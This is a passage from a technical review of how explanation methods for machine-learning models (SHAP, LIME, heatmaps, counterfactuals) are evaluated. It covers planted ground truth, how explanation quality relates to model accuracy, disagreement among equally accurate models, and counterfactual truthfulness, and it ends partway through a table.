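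Rashid and colleagues ran the same comparison on a trained ResNet50 with 81% accuracy, using only the 574 images in which the masked object matched the model's top label. The broad result carried over to this model. ShapBPT was again at or near the top on every score, although the rectangular version was slightly better on the one that measures how quickly the output rises as the top-ranked pixels are revealed. GradCAM matched the object masks about as well as ShapBPT did, but the ideal-model test could not include it because GradCAM needs the internal layers of a neural network.

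The original problem also returns with the trained models. On a vision transformer with 81% accuracy, the other methods highlighted a lot of background, and Rashid and colleagues describe the resulting maps as confused. They may be right, but a model that has learned to associate cows with meadows does use the background. They argue that any mismatch between the masks and what the model learned shouldn't bias the comparison, because all methods are tested under the same conditions. The triangle example shows that this doesn't follow, because the explainer that ignored the model scored higher even though both explainers were given the same model and graphs.

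An ideal model is an easy test, so an explainer that fails on it gives good reason for distrust on harder ones. Success is weaker evidence, because trained models combine features in ways that the ideal model doesn't. Researchers can narrow this gap by making the ideal model more complicated. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* uses three types of hand-built classifiers with rules relevant to real applications, and proves for each type that the features that can change the classification are the ones its designers intended.

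### Taking the answer from the trained model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained model and change the definition of the right answer. They separate the features responsible for the label from the features that influence the model's prediction, and grade explainers only on the second. For an input $x$ with a part $S_j$, the right answer is the change in the model's output when that part is missing:

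$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model. Suppose it gives the correct species a probability of 0.90 for a picture of a bird, 0.30 without the beak and 0.85 without the tail. The beak then has an importance of 0.60 and the tail 0.05. If the model did not use beaks, the beak's correct importance would be 0, even if the beak determined the species. In the triangle example, deleting any triangle edge changes the prediction from "house" to "cycle", so those three edges get full importance, the rest get none, and the correct explainer would no longer lose points.

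The method builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with six removable parts. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird is not a new kind of input for the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turn the birds into silhouettes, then turn each outline into a time series by recording its distance from the bird's center. They also create a table with three numerical features. In the table, "removing" a feature means lowering it by a hundredth of its range.

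They compared nine explainers using several scores. One is similarity, which measures how much two distributions of importance overlap and is 1 for a perfect match. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how good each model was.

| Data | Model's F1 | Explainer with the highest similarity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes | 0.89 | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 0.38 |
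| Time series | 0.63 | RISE | 0.52 |
| Three-feature table | 0.98 | Gradient | 0.98 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low F1 scores do not invalidate the evaluation, because the right answer is well defined "independently of model accuracy". The definition does hold at any accuracy, and the weakest model did not produce the lowest similarity, although the three kinds of data differ too much to compare directly. But a weak model's output may barely change when any part of the input is removed. The right answer is then close to zero everywhere, which leaves little for an explainer to find.

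The ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity, 0.29, but was best at separating important pixels from random ones, scoring 0.93, where chance would give 0.5. It distinguished the bird from the background but did not divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts.

Defining importance by the effect of a particular removal favors explainers that measure the same effect. Suppose a model outputs $0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2$, and the input has $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. Lowering each feature separately by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.005 for $x_1$ and 0.0025 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks twice as important. Lowering each to zero reduces the output by 0.1 and 0.2, so $x_2$ looks twice as important. Gradient, which scored 0.98, measures the effect of tiny changes, and the framework defines importance for the table in almost exactly that way.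 Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.64, measures the change from zero. The gap between the scores may therefore reflect the definition of importance more than how well each explainer describes the model.

Removing one part at a time also fails to measure importance correctly when evidence is redundant. If a model can recognize a species from either the beak or the tail, removing just one leaves the output unchanged, so both get an importance of 0. Shapley values would divide the credit equally, which seems to describe the model better, but they would be scored as wrong under the framework. Training on incomplete birds may make such redundancy more common, because the model has to recognize a bird from whatever parts are left.

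The framework requires data whose parts researchers can remove cleanly, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see it as a complement to tests on real applications. A scientist also could not use a high score as evidence about the world, such as evidence that the explanation found the features that determine the label.

Researchers who already have a planted dataset can easily test its assumption, because they can generate new inputs. For the house graphs, they could build some with only the triangle and others with only the square, then run the trained model on both. If it labels every graph with a triangle "house" and every graph without one "cycle", they should grade explainers on finding the triangle. The model may respond oddly to these graphs because it has never seen such shapes. Adding them to its training data might prevent that, but it could also change which shape the model learns to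 use.

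## How explanations change as the model becomes more accurate

A benchmark with planted features usually tests explainers on one trained model at a time. To find out how accuracy affects explanations, researchers have to train many models of varying accuracy on the same data. Liu and Udell did this in 2020 with 25 real datasets. They kept each test set fixed and trained models on smaller and smaller parts of the remaining data, which made the models less accurate. At each size, they drew 200 bootstrap samples (random draws in which the same example can appear more than once), trained a model on each, and ranked the features by importance.

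The study measured explanation quality in two ways, and both measures rose with accuracy. Stability is how similar the feature rankings are from one sample to the next, with changes near the top counting more. "Trueness" is how often the most common top-three ranking appears. For rankings of features across the whole model, SHAP combined with XGBoost, a model that adds up many small decision trees, did best at low accuracy. At high accuracy, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression gave better rankings.

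### Stable rankings can be wrong

The name "trueness" overstates what the measure shows, because nobody knows the true rankings for these datasets. It gives only an upper limit on how often the explainer's top three is correct. If the same top three appears in 90% of samples, either it is the true top three or the true one appears in at most 10%. An explainer that always lists the features alphabetically would score perfectly on both measures, whatever the model's accuracy.

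Some of the rise probably comes from sample size. Suppose two features have true weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 0.1 when the model has 400 training examples. The model then ranks the two features in the wrong order about 16% of the time. With 100 examples, the standard error doubles and the error rate rises to about 31%, even if accuracy hardly changes.

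Liu and Udell's result is still useful to developers, since a ranking from a small sample may well change when more data arrive. But the experiment can't show that more accurate models have truer explanations. Researchers need data whose real relationships they know to show that.

### Recovering the direction of an effect

The March 2026 version of *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* uses such data. The researchers first reviewed 181 business papers that apply SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% treat the explanations as evidence about the world. For example, a paper might claim that a feature makes customers leave, when SHAP showed only that the feature makes the model predict they will leave. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

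These percentages are rough, because the first search returned over a thousand papers and the researchers stopped screening once they had 150 suitable ones. They also counted statements that a feature "is associated with" the real outcome, which Freiesleben and colleagues defend when the methods are suitable. So the 42.5% is the share of papers that went from describing the model's prediction to making claims about the real outcome, and some of those claims may be true.

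To see how often that move fails, the researchers simulated 81 datasets from known formulas. Each has 5,000 examples and two equally common labels. They varied the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the correlation between two of them, the number of squared terms, and the number of interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. They then defined explanation quality in two ways:

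- Direction alignment tests one feature at a time. The researchers raise or lower the feature, hold the others fixed, and check whether its attribution moves the same way as the outcome in the true formula. The score is the share of checks that succeed, so guessing would give about 0.5.
- Strength alignment compares two importance rankings, one from explaining the trained model and one from explaining the true formula with the same method. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

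For each dataset, XGBoost models were trained with different settings and amounts of data until there were three in each of four accuracy bands, each 0.05 wide, between 0.70 and 0.90. This produced 972 models across all datasets. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 per band, or about 0.31 from the lowest band to the highest, which is a large gain since guessing already scores 0.5.

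These labels contain so little random noise that the true formula would get about 98% of them right, even in the simplest datasets, so the models in the lowest accuracy band had missed a lot. In a much noisier example from the same paper, XGBoost predicts with 72% accuracy who will download an app. The researchers report that similar models reach at least 98% when they reduce the noise. They argue that low accuracy makes alignment "unattainable for any post hoc explainer". This is right when a much better model is possible, but not when noise limits accuracy, as it seems to in the app example.

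High accuracy didn't guarantee alignment either. Most explanations of the best model found for each dataset matched the true formula well, but on a few datasets SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Even a perfect model can fail the direction test. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 - x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and average 0, and the model has learned exactly this formula. SHAP gives $x_1$ the value

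$$x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

because in half of the orders it reveals $x_1$ before $x_2$. For an input with $x_2 = 1.5$, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the outcome by 0.5 but raises the attribution of $x_1$ by 0.25. The directions conflict whenever $x_2$ lies between 1 and 2, which covers about 14% of inputs if $x_2$ follows a standard normal distribution. The SHAP values are correct by their own definition, but a reader who expects the outcome to rise with the attribution will be wrong about those inputs.

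### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers call a group of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* includes ten such models for each dataset, with accuracies within 3 percentage points of one another. In one 20-feature dataset, which the researchers picked as an illustration, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh for another. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks were about 10% of the list apart, or two places out of 20, though some features moved much further.

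Correlated features were the main cause of poor alignment. This was almost inevitable in the simulation, because a third of the datasets had a correlation of 1, which makes one feature an exact copy of another. Suppose the true formula gives the original a weight of 0.8 and the copy a weight of −0.6. Since the two are always equal, only the sum of their weights, 0.2, affects the label. A model can put a weight of 0.2 on either feature and 0 on the other, and still make exactly the same predictions as the true formula. If it puts the 0.2 on the copy, SHAP will correctly show that the model's output rises with the copy, although the true effect is negative. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two features would still be equal.

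Explanations of similarly accurate models also differ on real data, where features are rarely exact copies. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees, including XGBoost, and the fifth was logistic regression. Their average accuracies ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. The study compared the models' SHAP rankings two at a time, using only the test inputs to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5.

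The study trained 360 models, which form 720 pairs on shared data, and compared each pair on many inputs. This produced 93,510 comparisons, which the study often also calls "pairs". The models gave different labels to some of the other inputs, so they were not interchangeable.

Disagreement did not simply fall as accuracy rose, as three of the datasets illustrate:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy | Comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.5 |
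|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, real or forged | 4 | 100% | 12.3% |
| COMPAS, re-arrest of defendants | 7 | 67.2% | 39.7% |
| CNAE-9, short business texts | 856 | 94.3% | 61.4% |

Models can agree on an input and still have different explanations because SHAP depends on what the model would output for other inputs. Suppose one model computes $3x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_1 + 3x_2$, both features average 0, and a positive score means "offer". For an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, both models give a score of 4. SHAP gives the features 3 and 1 for the first model and 1 and 3 for the second, and both explanations are faithful. The models would treat an applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ differently, but if such applicants are rare, the models will be almost equally accurate. Two models that gave the same score to every possible input would have the same exact SHAP values, provided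 the calculation used the same background data.

Thackshanaramana B argues that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. This makes sense when the real relationship contains interactions, which trees can represent but an ordinary linear model can't. But the paper's main control is weak. Retraining XGBoost with different random seeds on the same data gave a correlation of exactly 1.000 every time. Thackshanaramana B takes this as proof that random variation in training plays no part, but XGBoost's default settings involve no randomness, so the retrained models were probably identical.

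Neural networks are a better control because their training involves chance. When two networks of the same type agreed on a prediction, their explanations still had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons. For models of different types, the correlation was below 0.5 in 40% to 49% of comparisons.

The study also used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression, which may account for part of the difference. When it applied LIME to all the models instead, on five datasets, the gap narrowed from 0.68 versus 0.42 to 0.66 versus 0.58. The paper attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

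These differences could change the result of an audit. In a census dataset with income as the label, XGBoost and logistic regression agreed on the label for each of 200 people, but their top three features differed for 99.5% of them. The top features were usually education, sex and age for logistic regression, and marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag logistic regression and might pass XGBoost. That could be a mistake, because the relationship feature has categories such as "husband" and "wife", which XGBoost may be using as a proxy for sex.

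### Larger models and expert masks

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that explanations improve with accuracy. Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 models from three families (ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformers) on two sets of chest X-rays and one set of pet photographs, in which people had outlined the diseased area or the animal. They measured explanation quality by how well the heatmap overlaps with the outlined area, called the mask. If the mask has 1,000 pixels, the main score is the share of the heatmap's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it.

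They ran 90 statistical tests of whether this score, or a second one, differed between smaller and larger models in the same family. The difference was significant in 42 tests, and the largest model came first in only 11 of those. Each family has two to four models, so chance alone would put the largest first in at least a quarter of the 42, or about 10. Larger models therefore had no visible advantage, and most of the differences were tiny.

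A larger model is not necessarily more accurate. On the COVID-19 and pet images, nearly every model was close to perfect, so accuracy varied little. On the third dataset, X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), the larger vision transformer was less accurate than the smaller one. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The values in the random-pixel column reflect the size of the masks, because the share of random pixels that fall inside a mask is proportional to its area.

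| Images | AUC of the models | Overlap score of random pixels | Overlap scores of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.03 |

The pneumothorax scores look alarmingly low for models with an AUC of up to 0.87, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on something outside the diseased area. They also point out that the masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, which makes a high score difficult. The pet results are hardly more impressive than the pneumothorax results when both are compared with random pixels. Most explanations of the pet models scored between 0.31 and 0.37, although those models were almost always right.

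The study's clearest comparison between a strong and a weak model also comes from the pet images. A DenseNet trained from scratch reached an AUC of 0.99, while the same architecture pretrained on chest X-rays reached 0.85. Their overlap scores differed by less than 0.03 for all five explainers, and for one explainer the weaker model scored higher. This is a single comparison, and the weaker model hadn't finished learning when training stopped, but it shows that overlap with the mask doesn't have to increase with accuracy.

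Low overlap between a heatmap and the region an expert marked can mean that the model relies on other parts of the image or that the explainer misdescribes the model. Cedro and Chlebus therefore also randomized the weights in ten random layers of some models and compared the heatmaps from before and after. The correlation between them was between 0.14 and 0.41 for a ResNet trained from scratch, depending on the explainer, and at most 0.10 for a pretrained ResNet. The pretrained model's heatmaps thus depended more on what it had learned. Yet across the study's 60 tests of pretraining, pretrained models had significantly better overlap in 15 and models trained from scratch in another 15. An explanation can therefore depend heavily on the trained weights without matching the expert's region.

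### Do explanations change with predictions?

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) defines an explanation's quality by how closely its changes track changes in the prediction, which requires no masks or true formulas. For each of four image datasets, the study used 30,000 small neural networks with the same architecture but different training settings, such as the learning rate. For each image, it measured how much changing a setting altered the prediction and the heatmap, then calculated the correlation between the two effects. An "explanation" that just repeats the prediction would have a correlation of 1, which the study treats as the ideal even though such an explanation would be useless to a reader.

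The researchers sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. For two explainers, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation generally rose with accuracy, but it stayed moderate and fell again in the top 1% of networks. The researchers then gave the explainers randomly swapped predictions to estimate how much of a setting's effect on the heatmap passes through the prediction. By this measure, the distance from the ideal grew in the most accurate groups. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, most of the effect did not pass through the prediction.

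The most accurate 1% of these small networks were right only 50% to 57% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of object, but 97% to 98% of the time on MNIST, which has handwritten digits.

Karimi and colleagues find the growing distance concerning because people are most likely to use the best models, but its cause is hard to determine. Accurate networks make nearly the same predictions, so differences in their predictions can explain little of the difference between their heatmaps. But a faithful explanation should also change when the model reaches the same prediction in another way. If a new training setting turned $3x_1 + x_2$ into $x_1 + 3x_2$, the applicant from the earlier example would still have a score of 4, while the correct attributions would switch from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3. In the study, this change would count against the explainer just as much as a change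 caused by irrelevant details of the network.

### Fitting the results together

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare explanations with different things:

| Measure of quality | What researchers compare the explanation with | Did it rise with accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Explanations of models trained on other samples | Yes |
| Direction alignment | The true formula | Yes |
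| Strength alignment | An explanation of the true formula | Yes |
| Overlap with a mask | The region that a person marked | No clear sign, but accuracy varied little |
| Changing together | Changes in the prediction | For two of four explainers, except in the top 1% |

In the chain $f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$, $f$ is the world, $h$ is the model and $g$ is the explanation. Accuracy concerns the link between $f$ and $h$. A model that is much less accurate than the data allow fails to capture part of how the world works, and no explainer can recover that part from the model. This is why direction alignment rose so steeply across the four bands. Near the highest accuracy the data allow, many models fit about equally well while using different features. A scientist who explains only one of these models can't tell from its accuracy whether it uses the right features.

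None of the five measures tests the link between $h$ and $g$ directly, because none compares the explanation with independent evidence of what the model uses. The alphabetical explainer would score 1 on strength alignment as well as on stability, since it would produce the same list for the model and for the true formula. Accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness either. If someone reverses every true label in the test set of a two-label model with 90% accuracy, its accuracy falls to 10%, but the model and its explanation don't change, so the explanation is exactly as faithful as before. To find out how faithful it is, researchers need to test the model itself, for example with a removal test that uses a random explainer for comparison.

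### Agreement as a warning sign

A scientist usually has no true formula to compare with, but she can train several good models and check whether their explanations agree. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* tests this idea on the ten models for each dataset. Explanation agreement is the average rank correlation between the models' feature rankings, taken two models at a time. Prediction agreement is the average share of inputs to which two models give the same label. The table gives the correlation of each with alignment across the 81 datasets:

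| Explainer | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

When the models' SHAP rankings agreed, they also tended to match the ranking from the true formula. Across datasets, this agreement had a correlation of 0.792 with strength alignment, accounting for about 63% of the variation. Agreement between predictions accounted for less than 1%, so checking only that the models make the same predictions would miss poor alignment. Each kind of agreement accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in direction alignment.

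Part of the 0.792 may come from near-ties. If two features have true weights of 0.50 and 0.49, equally good models will often rank them in opposite orders. This lowers both agreement and alignment, but it wouldn't badly mislead anyone. A scientist who finds low agreement should check whether the models' rankings differ for features of very different importance or only for features of similar importance.

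Thackshanaramana B proposes a similar check for a single input. It averages the rank correlation over all pairs of models that make the same prediction. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs in 89.2% of cases, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These cutoffs come from the same datasets as the percentages, so they may work less well elsewhere. The check predicts what another model's explanation will look like, but it doesn't test whether that explanation is true.

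Explanations from ten versions of XGBoost will probably agree more than those from a mixture of trees, linear models and neural networks, so comparing only similar models can hide disagreement that a more varied group would reveal. Even a varied group can share a mistake. In the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues assembled, the source of each X-ray matched the diagnosis exactly, so different kinds of network could all have learned to use the laterality markers. Their heatmaps would then agree, and a scientist comparing them would have no warning of the mistake.

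Averaging the explanations of several models does not reliably correct them. The main text of *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reports that averaging over the ten models improved SHAP's direction alignment, but the appendix reports that averaging significantly lowered it. Both report that some explanations remained badly wrong.

When equally accurate models have different explanations, an explanation of one model may not be true of the world, but it can still be correct about that model. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her a loan needs an explanation of the model the lender used, even if nine other equally accurate models would have refused her for different reasons.

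## Reading a counterfactual from an inaccurate model

A refused applicant who receives a counterfactual learns something about where the lender's model changes its decision, but how much she learns depends on how the explainer searched. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes weak counterfactuals, which reveal the model's label at one other point, from strong ones, where every closer point keeps the original label. Suppose the model refuses her at an income of £30,000 and accepts her at £45,000. If £45,000 is a strong counterfactual, the model also refuses her at every income in between, but if it is a weak one, the model might already accept her at £38,000.

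Neither kind shows where the true boundary between the classes lies, and the boundary of a model that makes mistakes differs from the true one in at least some places.

### Four possible cases

With two labels, a valid counterfactual falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model labelled the original correctly and whether the change alters the true class. The meadow detector from the cow-and-camel example, which labels any animal in a meadow "cow" and any animal in a desert "camel", can produce all four.

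| Original prediction | True class | Example | New prediction | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes | Cow in meadow becomes camel in desert | Right | The two inputs really belong to different classes, and the model separates them |
| Right | Stays the same | Cow in meadow becomes cow in desert | Wrong | The model responds to something that does not determine the class |
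| Wrong | Stays the same | Cow in desert becomes cow in meadow | Right | The change removes what misled the model |
| Wrong | Changes | Cow in desert becomes camel in meadow | Wrong | The model has this pair backwards, and so will anyone who trusts its labels |

People who read a counterfactual as a fact about the world usually assume that the model's predictions for the original and the counterfactual are both right. Even when they are, comparing the two inputs does not show which part of the change mattered to the model. Someone who sees a cow in a meadow turn into a camel in a desert may well think the meadow detector responded to the animal, though it responds only to the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in which the explainer changes only the mouth in a photograph and the person really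 is smiling afterwards. The paper treats such a "true" counterfactual as a sign that the model decides for valid reasons, and recommends changing one concept at a time.

*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) calls a counterfactual truthful if it flips the predicted label and the new label is correct. This definition excludes the two cases where the new prediction is wrong, but it includes the cow that moves from desert to meadow. That pair is useful for debugging but doesn't show how cows differ from camels.

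The four cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers often know the original input's true label, but nobody has labelled the counterfactual, because the explainer has only just created it. Validity is the same in all four cases, and none of the fidelity scores described earlier uses the counterfactual's true label. Researchers need an expert, an experiment or a second classifier to find that label.

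### A boundary in the wrong place

A model can be quite accurate and still produce many counterfactuals that leave the true class unchanged. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class is "high" from 0.5 upward and "low" below that. A model that puts the boundary at 0.6 mislabels only the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, so its accuracy is 90%. The nearest counterfactual is 0.6 for inputs below 0.6, and just below 0.6 for all other inputs. The true class at both values is "high", so the counterfactual leaves the true class unchanged for every input from 0.5 upward, which is half of them.

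| Input | Share of inputs | Original prediction | Counterfactual | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% | Right | 0.6 | Changes to "high" |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | Wrong | 0.6 | Stays "high" |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | Right | Just below 0.6 | Stays "high" |

Every counterfactual is valid, but only half change the true class. Those from "high" to "low" all fail to change it because they stop just below 0.6, where the true class is still "high".

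If we move the model's boundary to 0.51, its accuracy rises to 99%. The counterfactuals for inputs above 0.51 now land just below 0.51, so they miss the true boundary by 0.01 instead of 0.1. They are still on the "high" side of it, however, so the true class changes for the same half of the inputs as before. That share jumps to 100% only when the two boundaries coincide.

The share is one half here because half of the inputs are truly "low". If the true boundary were 0.2, a model with its boundary at either 0.3 or 0.1 would still be 90% accurate, but 20% of the counterfactuals would change the true class in the first case and 80% in the second. Real inputs have many features, and a model's boundary can be too far to one side in some places and too far to the other in others. We therefore can't work out from accuracy alone how many counterfactuals change the true class.

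### Adding a safety margin

An explainer can allow for a misplaced boundary by going some distance past it. With a margin of 0.15, inputs above 0.6 land at 0.45 instead of just below 0.6, and their true class changes. This table gives the share of inputs whose true class changes with different margins:

| Model's boundary | Accuracy | No margin | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
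| 0.6 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.51 | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% |

The more accurate model needs a much smaller margin. In both rows the highest share equals the accuracy, because a margin cannot help with inputs the model labelled wrongly. For example, an input of 0.55 is already "high", and the explainer moves it further up.

The drawback of the margin is that the counterfactual is no longer the smallest change that works. For the model with its boundary at 0.6, a margin of 0.15 increases the average distance between an input and its counterfactual from 0.26 to 0.41.

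Accuracy also doesn't determine how large the margin must be. If only 1% of the inputs lay between 0.5 and 0.6, a model with its boundary at 0.6 would have 99% accuracy, but its counterfactuals would still need a margin of more than 0.1. Since nobody knows the true boundary, explainers often set the margin by the model's confidence, for instance by requiring a probability of 0.9 for the new label instead of just over 0.5. This works only if the confidence is reliable. If the model's probability of "low" rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the input falls from 0.61 to 0.59, the explainer will stop at 0.59, where the true class is still "high".

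Another option is to discard counterfactuals about which the model is uncertain. Teufel and colleagues tried this with models that predict a continuous property of a molecule. They generated every chemically valid molecule within a few edits of the original and kept the ten whose predictions differed most from the original's. For such models, they call a counterfactual truthful if its error range doesn't overlap the original's. Each range extends above and below the true value by the size of the prediction error. Suppose the original has a true value of 2 and a prediction of 2.5, so its range is 1.5 to 2.5. A counterfactual with a true value of 4 and a prediction of 5 has a range of 3 to 5, so it counts as truthful. If its true value were 3, its range would be 1 to 5 and it would not count.

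Choosing the largest predicted changes probably also selects some of the model's largest errors, which makes a filter more useful. The best filter Teufel and colleagues tested combined several networks that each predicted the property and their own uncertainty, and it substantially raised the share of truthful counterfactuals. They could measure this only on tasks where they could obtain the true value of any new molecule. This kind of filter also misses errors that all the networks share. If every network wrongly put the boundary at 0.6, they would all make the same mistake about 0.59, and the filter would not catch it.

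### Counterfactuals from regions without data

In the boundary example, the model has learned roughly the right rule. But a model can also assign labels arbitrarily in regions where it had no training examples, and an explainer that searches for the nearest point with a different label may return one from such a region. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls such a point an unjustified counterfactual.

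A counterfactual $e$ is justified if some training example $a$ has the same predicted label, that label is correct for $a$, and a continuous path leads from $a$ to $e$ without crossing the model's boundary. If $h(t)$ is the point on the path at step $t$, with $h(0) = a$ and $h(1) = e$, then

$$f(h(t)) = f(e) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $f$ is the model. In practice, the researchers replace the path with a chain of points, each a short step from the next.

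Their first test measures how common unjustified counterfactuals are near an input. They find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in the other class, and use its distance as the radius of a neighborhood around the input. They then run the model on many random points in this neighborhood and link points that get the other label and are close to each other. If a group of linked points never connects to a correctly labelled training example, even when the search widens, its points are unjustified.

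Their second test runs three existing explainers (HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE) on inputs for which more than 25% of the nearby counterfactuals are unjustified, and checks what they return. The last column gives the range across the three explainers.

| Dataset and model | Inputs with any unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share unjustified | Justified results on high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
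| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Re-arrest, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

The 0.05% for the iris flowers can't be right. The last column implies that at least one flower was above the 25% threshold, and because the test set has only a few dozen flowers, that one alone would raise the average to more than 0.5%. On the re-arrest data, the explainers did much better than the average share suggests. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS avoids some unjustified regions because it looks for high confidence and so moves further from the input, which gives it a kind of safety margin.

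A highly accurate model can still produce unjustified counterfactuals. A forest of only three trees had 98% accuracy on held-out half-moon data, yet it had a pocket of the wrong label with no training example of that label inside. Logistic regression, by contrast, has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, however inaccurate it is. Two models with the same accuracy can also have different artifacts. On a two-feature version of the iris data, a random forest and a support vector machine both had 0.78 accuracy, but the forest had a small stray patch among the training examples, while the support vector machine had a questionable region far from them.

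*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for models built on large pretrained networks. Changing only the final linear layer altered the counterfactuals while accuracy stayed about the same. The counterfactuals differed because of how close the decision boundary was to the input and whether there were data near the point where the prediction changed.

A counterfactual can be checked by its distance from real data as well as by whether a path connects it to that data. The workshop paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly labelled example of its new class, then divides it by that example's distance from its own nearest neighbor in the class. For one flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82, which is unremarkable, while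 the one from HCLS scored 12.98, which places it far outside the data. A counterfactual can pass this check and still lie in an isolated pocket, so the two checks complement each other.

Neither check shows that a counterfactual's new label is correct. In the boundary example, the model labels 0.59 "low", and a path connects that point to a correctly labelled training example at 0.4 without crossing the model's boundary. The counterfactual is therefore justified, and it may also be close to real "low" examples, but its true class is "high". Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model, also count as justified. The definition is still useful for rejecting counterfactuals that no training data supports.

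### Faithfulness before plausibility

To avoid strange counterfactuals, many explainers use a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three explainers to turn a nine into a seven. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which searches for the smallest change, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. Another, which favours high confidence, returned something like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches among images that a separate generative model can produce, and its result looked much more like a seven.

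The network gave all three images a high probability of being a seven, so we cannot use validity to decide which one best describes the network. The realism that makes one image the most tempting choice comes from the generative model. A developer who sees only that image may believe that the network has learned what a seven looks like, when it would also classify an almost unchanged nine as a seven.

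Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two properties. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real members of the new class, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. They argue that faithfulness should come first, and that a counterfactual should be plausible only as far as the model has learned the data. Their explainer, ECCCo, minimizes

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda_1\,\text{distance} + \lambda_2\,\text{energy} + \lambda_3\,\text{uncertainty}$$

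The classification loss pushes the input toward the new label, and the distance term keeps it close to the original input. The energy is the model's raw score for the new class with its sign reversed, so inputs the model scores highly for that class have low energy. The uncertainty term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to list every label that is reasonable for an input at a chosen error rate. ECCCo penalizes inputs for which this list is long.

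The researchers measure faithfulness as the counterfactual's average distance from samples of the new class, which they generate from the model's own energy. They measure plausibility as its average distance from real examples. The table shows results on California housing data for ordinary networks, which learn only to classify, and joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic inputs during training. Lower is better in both columns.

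| Model | Explainer | Distance from the model's samples | Distance from real examples |
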